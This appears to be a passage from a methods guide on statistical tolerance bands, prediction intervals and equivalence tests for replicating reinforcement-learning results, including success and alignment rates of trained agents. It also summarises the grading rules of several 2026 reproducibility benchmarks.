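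The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the data are compatible with no change but also with a serious decline. Even without the correction, a gap would have had to reach about 15 points to be significant. The test alone doesn't settle whether the rate changed. Since the checks found no difference apart from the seeds, noise is the most likely explanation, and the researcher should report the pooled 81% as the best estimate, alongside both batches.

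## Setting a tolerance band for replication

A tolerance band is the range around a reported rate within which a replication counts as agreeing with it. The right width depends on the question being asked. A researcher can publish the band with the original result, so that everyone knows what would count as a disagreement before anyone trains new agents.

| Question | Band | What sets its width |
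|---|---|---|
| Does replaying a stored run reproduce it? | Exact match | Nothing, or rounding error |
| Is a new batch compatible with the old one? | Prediction interval | The spread between runs and the number of runs |
| Is any difference too small to matter? | Equivalence margin | The consequences of a difference |

### Replaying a stored run

Replaying a stored run of a deterministic program should give the same result to the last digit, and any difference means that something has changed. *Auditability Is Not One Property* applies this standard to its logs of trained agents. A checking program restarts the environment from the recorded seed, repeats each recorded action, and verifies that the resulting state and reward exactly equal the logged values. An earlier version compared only summary statistics, which can match even when the log is wrong.

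A standard that requires an exact match should cover only what affects the result. In the same project, the fingerprint of each training update at first included a counter and a label, so two runs with identical training had different fingerprints.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), a paper on tracking software components, scores byte-identical output separately from numerical agreement within a tolerance that allows for rounding differences. In reinforcement learning, these differences can compound until they exceed a small tolerance, so replaying a stored run on the original machine is safer.

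New training seeds need a different standard. *Auditability Is Not One Property* reports intervals over test episodes but does not estimate the variance between seeds, on the grounds that eight seeds are too few. This seems overcautious. If scores are roughly normally distributed, eight runs give the standard deviation to within a factor of about two, which is enough for a first tolerance band.

Exact match can also be unrealistic for an alignment rate that depends on a language model's judgement. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model on a shared server to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent 100 identical requests the next day. They had required in advance that 99% of the rankings stay the same, but only 78% did. In later tests, even requests repeated on the same day gave the same ranking only about 80% of the time, so the 99% standard was unachievable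 from the start.

The measured stability also depended on the unit of comparison. In the same 100 replays, the model's first choice stayed the same 95% of the time, and the order of any two candidates stayed the same 98.6% of the time. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing the unit that matches the claim, so a claim that depends only on the first choice doesn't need a stable full ranking.

### Predicting where a new batch should fall

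Suppose the first batch has n runs with standard deviation s, and a new batch will have m runs. If nothing but the seeds changes, the prediction interval for the new batch's average is:

first batch's mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

The square root comes from adding the variances of the two averages, as in the earlier formula for the gap between batches. The t multiplier depends only on n, because the estimate of s comes from the first batch alone.

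For the success rate in the worked example, the 95% interval is 0.84 ± 2.78 × 0.096 × √(2/5), or 0.84 ± 0.17. Capped at 1, the interval is 0.67 to 1.00, and the new batch's success rate of 0.78 is well inside it. More new runs would narrow the interval, but it can't become narrower than the first batch's confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.96.

A common mistake is to use the first batch's 95% confidence interval as the tolerance band. This is too narrow because it accounts for random variation in the first batch but not in the second. With five runs in each batch, the second average would fall outside the interval about 12% of the time, instead of 5%, even if nothing had changed.

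For alignment, the formula gives 0.988 ± 0.023, or 0.965 to 1.00 after the cap. This range is too narrow because the first five runs included no agent like run 7. If 10% of seeds produce such an agent, 41% of new batches of five will include at least one. A single one lowers the batch average to about 0.8, so the supposed 95% interval would miss more than 40% of batch averages.

A limit on the number of misaligned runs works better than an interval recalculated after run 7. Based on all ten runs, the recalculated interval for the average of the next five is 0.53 to 1.00, which is wide enough to include a batch with two badly misaligned agents.

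### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A new batch that falls inside the prediction interval is compatible with no change, but it may also be compatible with a large change. In the worked example, the new success rate could be 16 points lower than the first and still fall inside. If s is 0.10 and each batch has five runs, a method whose true success rate has fallen by 10 points will pass about three times in four. Using fewer runs widens the interval, which makes it easier for a replication to pass.

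Showing that two results are practically the same requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test has to rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other a rise that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, the results count as equivalent. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin.

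In the worked example, the 90% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 18.5 points to a rise of 6.5. The data therefore don't establish equivalence for a margin of 5, 10 or 15 points, although the new batch's result was well inside the prediction interval.

A measured difference can fall inside the margin and still be too uncertain to show equivalence. Zhu and Zhang tested whether their model's rankings agreed less from one day to the next than within a day. They decided beforehand that a gap below 3 points would count as ordinary instability and a gap of at least 10 points as a real effect of the day. Over two days the gap was 0.5 points, but its 95% interval ran from −3 to +4, and only 87% of the resampled gaps fell within 3 points of zero. A second round over five days gave the same gap with an interval from −1 to +3, and 99.8% of the resampled gaps were within the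 limit, so only the second round gave good evidence of equivalence.

If two methods really are the same, the number of runs per batch for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence is:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² s² / margin²

The value 1.645 is the threshold for each 5% one-sided test, and 1.28 gives an 80% chance that both tests succeed. With s at 0.10, a 10-point margin requires about 18 runs per batch and a 5-point margin about 70. With five runs per batch, the 90% interval typically extends 12 points on either side of the measured difference, so it would usually extend past a 10-point margin even if the two averages were identical.

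Adding runs only to the new batch can't narrow the interval indefinitely. With s at 0.10 and five runs in the first batch, even unlimited new runs would leave it at about ±7 points. A 5-point margin therefore requires enlarging the first batch too. In the fly-brain study, Park would have needed about 100 seeds for a margin of ±0.10 fitness units.

With very large batches, a result can fall outside the prediction interval and still be equivalent. If each batch has 200 runs and s is 0.10, the prediction interval is about ±2 points, so a 3-point gap falls outside it but within a 5-point margin. The difference is then probably real but too small to matter.

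### What a strict band costs

Many people would require a replication to land within 5 points of the original. The table below shows how often an unchanged method would pass this rule, assuming that scores are roughly bell-shaped and both batches are the same size.

| Runs per batch | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 46% | 24% |
| 5 | 89% | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 97% | 74% | 42% |
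| 20 | over 99% | 89% | 57% |

With five runs per batch and s at 0.10, an unchanged method would fail 43% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, the band would have to widen to ±12.4 points, or each batch would need about 31 runs.

The same rule is much more lenient if the researcher compares the pooled result with the first batch. An unchanged method then passes about 89% of the time. But a method whose true success rate has fallen by 10 points passes 50% of the time, up from 21% when the batches are kept separate. A tolerance band should therefore specify which two results it compares.

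A 5-point band is far too strict for rates that count whole runs, because two batches of five runs meet it only if they have the same number of passes. If each run has an 80% chance of passing, this happens 32% of the time.

Zhu and Zhang suggest measuring the noise in a pilot and simulating the tolerance rule before adopting it. They would keep a rule only if an unchanged system passes at least 90% of the time and a degraded one passes at most 10% of the time. They estimate that they could have learned from a pilot using about 2% of their requests that their own thresholds were unreachable.

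With five runs per batch and s at 0.10, the 5-point band misses both targets, because an unchanged system passes 57% of the time and a system that is 10 points worse passes 21% of the time. A band of ±11 points would meet both targets if the degraded system were 20 points worse, with pass rates of 92% and 8%. Distinguishing no change from a 10-point fall takes about 18 runs per batch and a band of ±5.6 points. Narrowing the band without adding runs rejects more good replications.

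### Rules that researchers use

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tolerance on measured variation. It tested whether AI agents could reproduce 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers, after five people had repeated the experiment behind each result. An agent's result had to fall inside the 95% prediction interval around those five results, or within 1% of their average if that range was wider.

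Each agent submitted one result, so m is 1 and the interval extends about three standard deviations in each direction. If a paper reported an average over several seeds, that average counted as one result, for both the references and the agent. Mixing such averages with single runs would make the interval too wide or too narrow. The rule also rejected results that were much better than expected, because they too suggest the agent ran a different experiment.

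Wang and colleagues also tried an 80% interval, which is 45% narrower. This lowered the agents' success rates by 7 to 20 points with the papers' original code, but by only 3 or 4 points with repaired code and clear instructions. The repaired code helped every agent under both intervals, but the percentage of results that "reproduce" depends on the width of the band.

A result can fall inside the band even if nobody ran the right experiment. Of the 3,473 results from the original code that fell inside the 95% band, an AI auditor rejected 330, or nearly 10%, for problems such as copying a value or calculating the wrong statistic.

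In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. For the 62 results that were single numbers, the agent's number had to be within 5% of the published one, unless the paper gave its own tolerance. When a paper claimed only that one method beats another, the agent just had to find that the same method did better. The grader noted whether a result varied between seeds, but this could not change the verdict. Nobody could loosen the band during grading.

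In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of these misses came from seeds or hardware and how many from the agent's errors. These misses made up 28% of attempts when the agent had to train the model itself and 18% when the paper's authors had released a trained one. Extra noise from training would produce this pattern, but training also gives the agent more chances to make mistakes.

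One target was a success rate of 86.7%, so the band ran from about 82.4% to 91.0%. The trained model was available for that task, so test noise was the only source of variation. If the agent had needed to train the model, and single runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect replication would have landed inside the band only 46% of the time.

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds a middle grade. A number within 5% of the target is "Reproduced", one between 5% and 10% away is "Close", and anything further away is "Not reproduced". The paper allows rounding differences if the target has a specified number of decimal places.

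The next table applies the three rules to the worked example, with the prediction interval adapted to a new batch of five runs.

| Rule | Success rate | Alignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% prediction interval, as in Wang and colleagues | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Within 5%, as in Salunkhe and colleagues | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Graded rule from *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, new batch | Close | Not reproduced |
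| The same graded rule, pooled result | Reproduced | Close |

The last row shows how pooling can hide a bad agent. One agent in the new batch misbehaved in 95% of its episodes, yet the pooled alignment rate is only 9.6% below the original and counts as "Close". The new batch's alignment rate fails all three rules on its own, but none of the rules can distinguish one very bad agent from five mediocre ones.

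Relative tolerances can also give inconsistent results for rates near 0 or 1. If alignment falls from 98.8% to 98.0%, the relative change is 0.8%, well within a 5% tolerance. Measured as misalignment, the same change is a rise from 1.2% to 2.0%, or 67%, which is far outside the tolerance. If the original misalignment rate is zero, 5% of it is also zero, and *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* then requires an exact zero apart from rounding. Tolerances in percentage points avoid this problem because they give the same result for alignment and misalignment.

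### Fixed or variance-based

The main advantage of a fixed band is simplicity, since it is the same for every study and anyone can apply it without knowing the spread between runs. It is also hard to manipulate, because a researcher can't widen it by producing noisier results.

Even with a fixed band, repeated attempts make a replication more likely to pass. If the replicator trains another batch after a failure and reports whichever of the two passes, the pass rate in the earlier example rises from 57% to 79%. A method that has become worse also becomes more likely to pass. The protocol of Wang and colleagues forbids repeating a valid measurement to get closer to the published score, and any tolerance band needs a similar rule.

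A more basic weakness is that the same band is harder to pass when results vary more between runs. With five runs per batch, an unchanged method passes the 5-point rule 89% of the time if s is 0.05, but only 31% of the time if s is 0.20. A failed replication is some evidence of a change in the first case and almost none in the second.

A variance-based band corrects for this, but one objection is that it rewards noisy work. After three runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the prediction interval for the mean of another three is ±70 points. Almost no result could contradict such a study, and researchers could keep the band this wide by training only a few agents.

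A wide band accurately reflects how little the original study established, but it helps only if readers see how wide it is. Wang and colleagues therefore label a result as more variable when its five reference scores span more than 10% of the published value. This applied to 328 of their 1,029 results.

Labeling rates as stable or more variable based on their spread can miss rare failures. In the worked example, the first five success rates span 30% of their average and would count as more variable, while the first five alignment rates span only 3% of theirs and would count as stable. A minimum width of 1% of the average doesn't help, because the alignment interval is already wider than that, at ±2.3 points.

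If the prediction interval is wider than the equivalence margin, a new batch that falls inside the interval should count as undecided, not as a pass. Otherwise, a noisy study would be easier to replicate just because its interval is wide. The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference, not on the spread between runs, which determines how many runs a replication needs.

### A specification to copy

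The plan below is for someone repeating the worked example with a new set-up, such as a rewritten training program. The limits are only examples, and each researcher should choose limits that fit the decision they are making.

- **Replay check:** replay one stored agent on the original machine. Every action and reward must match exactly.
- **Success margin:** 10 percentage points in either direction, because a larger change would affect which training method we choose.
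- **Alignment limit:** fewer than 10% of seeds may produce a misaligned agent, meaning one that meets the alignment criterion in under 80% of its episodes.
- **Runs:** 14 with the original set-up, including the first five, and 29 with the new one. Report every run.
- **Success verdict:** pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the set-ups lies wholly inside the margin, fail if it lies wholly outside, and otherwise undecided.
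- **Alignment verdict:** pass if none of the 29 new runs is misaligned, fail if seven or more are, and otherwise undecided.
- **Overall verdict:** pass if both rates pass, fail if either fails, and otherwise undecided.
- **Further runs:** none under this plan, whatever the verdict.

The alignment limit sets the number of new runs at 29, the fewest clean runs that put the 95% upper bound below 10%. With 29 new runs, 14 runs of the original set-up are enough for an 80% chance of passing the success margin if the set-ups are equivalent and s is 0.10. If s is larger, the success verdict is more likely to be undecided, but the chance of wrongly passing stays at or below 5%.

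This means training 38 more agents in total, which would take about three hours if each took 4.7 minutes, as Reveron-Fonseca's memory-free agents did. For agents that take longer to train, the researcher may have to accept wider limits. A 20% limit on misaligned agents, for example, requires only 14 runs with no misaligned agents.

A good method will often fail a plan that allows no misaligned runs. If 2% of seeds produce a misaligned agent, the method has only a 56% chance of passing such a plan with 29 runs. A 46-run plan that allows one misaligned agent establishes the same 10% limit, and the method would have a 77% chance of passing it. The researcher has to choose between the plans before training begins.

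Both rates have to pass, so testing two doesn't make a false pass more likely, and the pass verdict needs no correction for multiple tests. Testing two rates does make a false failure more likely, because either rate can cause one.

If the researcher picked the first batch because its score was high, regression towards the mean is likely, so that batch should not count towards the 14 original runs.

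The plan also needs a reliable date. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published model that predicts a robot's movements, and saved the decision rules to a dated public record before collecting the data, with one exception. That rule was recorded 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, so Singh withdrew the claim that it was preregistered.

Singh also shows why "undecided" must be a possible verdict. Some comparisons used only four independent test sequences, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/8, and Singh reported them as unresolved even when the same method did better on all four. Ten episodes were enough to settle another comparison, in which the same method did better every time (p = 0.002).

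Under this plan, a method with six misaligned agents out of 29 would get an undecided verdict on alignment, because six could still occur by chance if the true share were just below 10%. Anyone deciding whether to use the agents should treat that verdict as a failure to show that the method is reliable.
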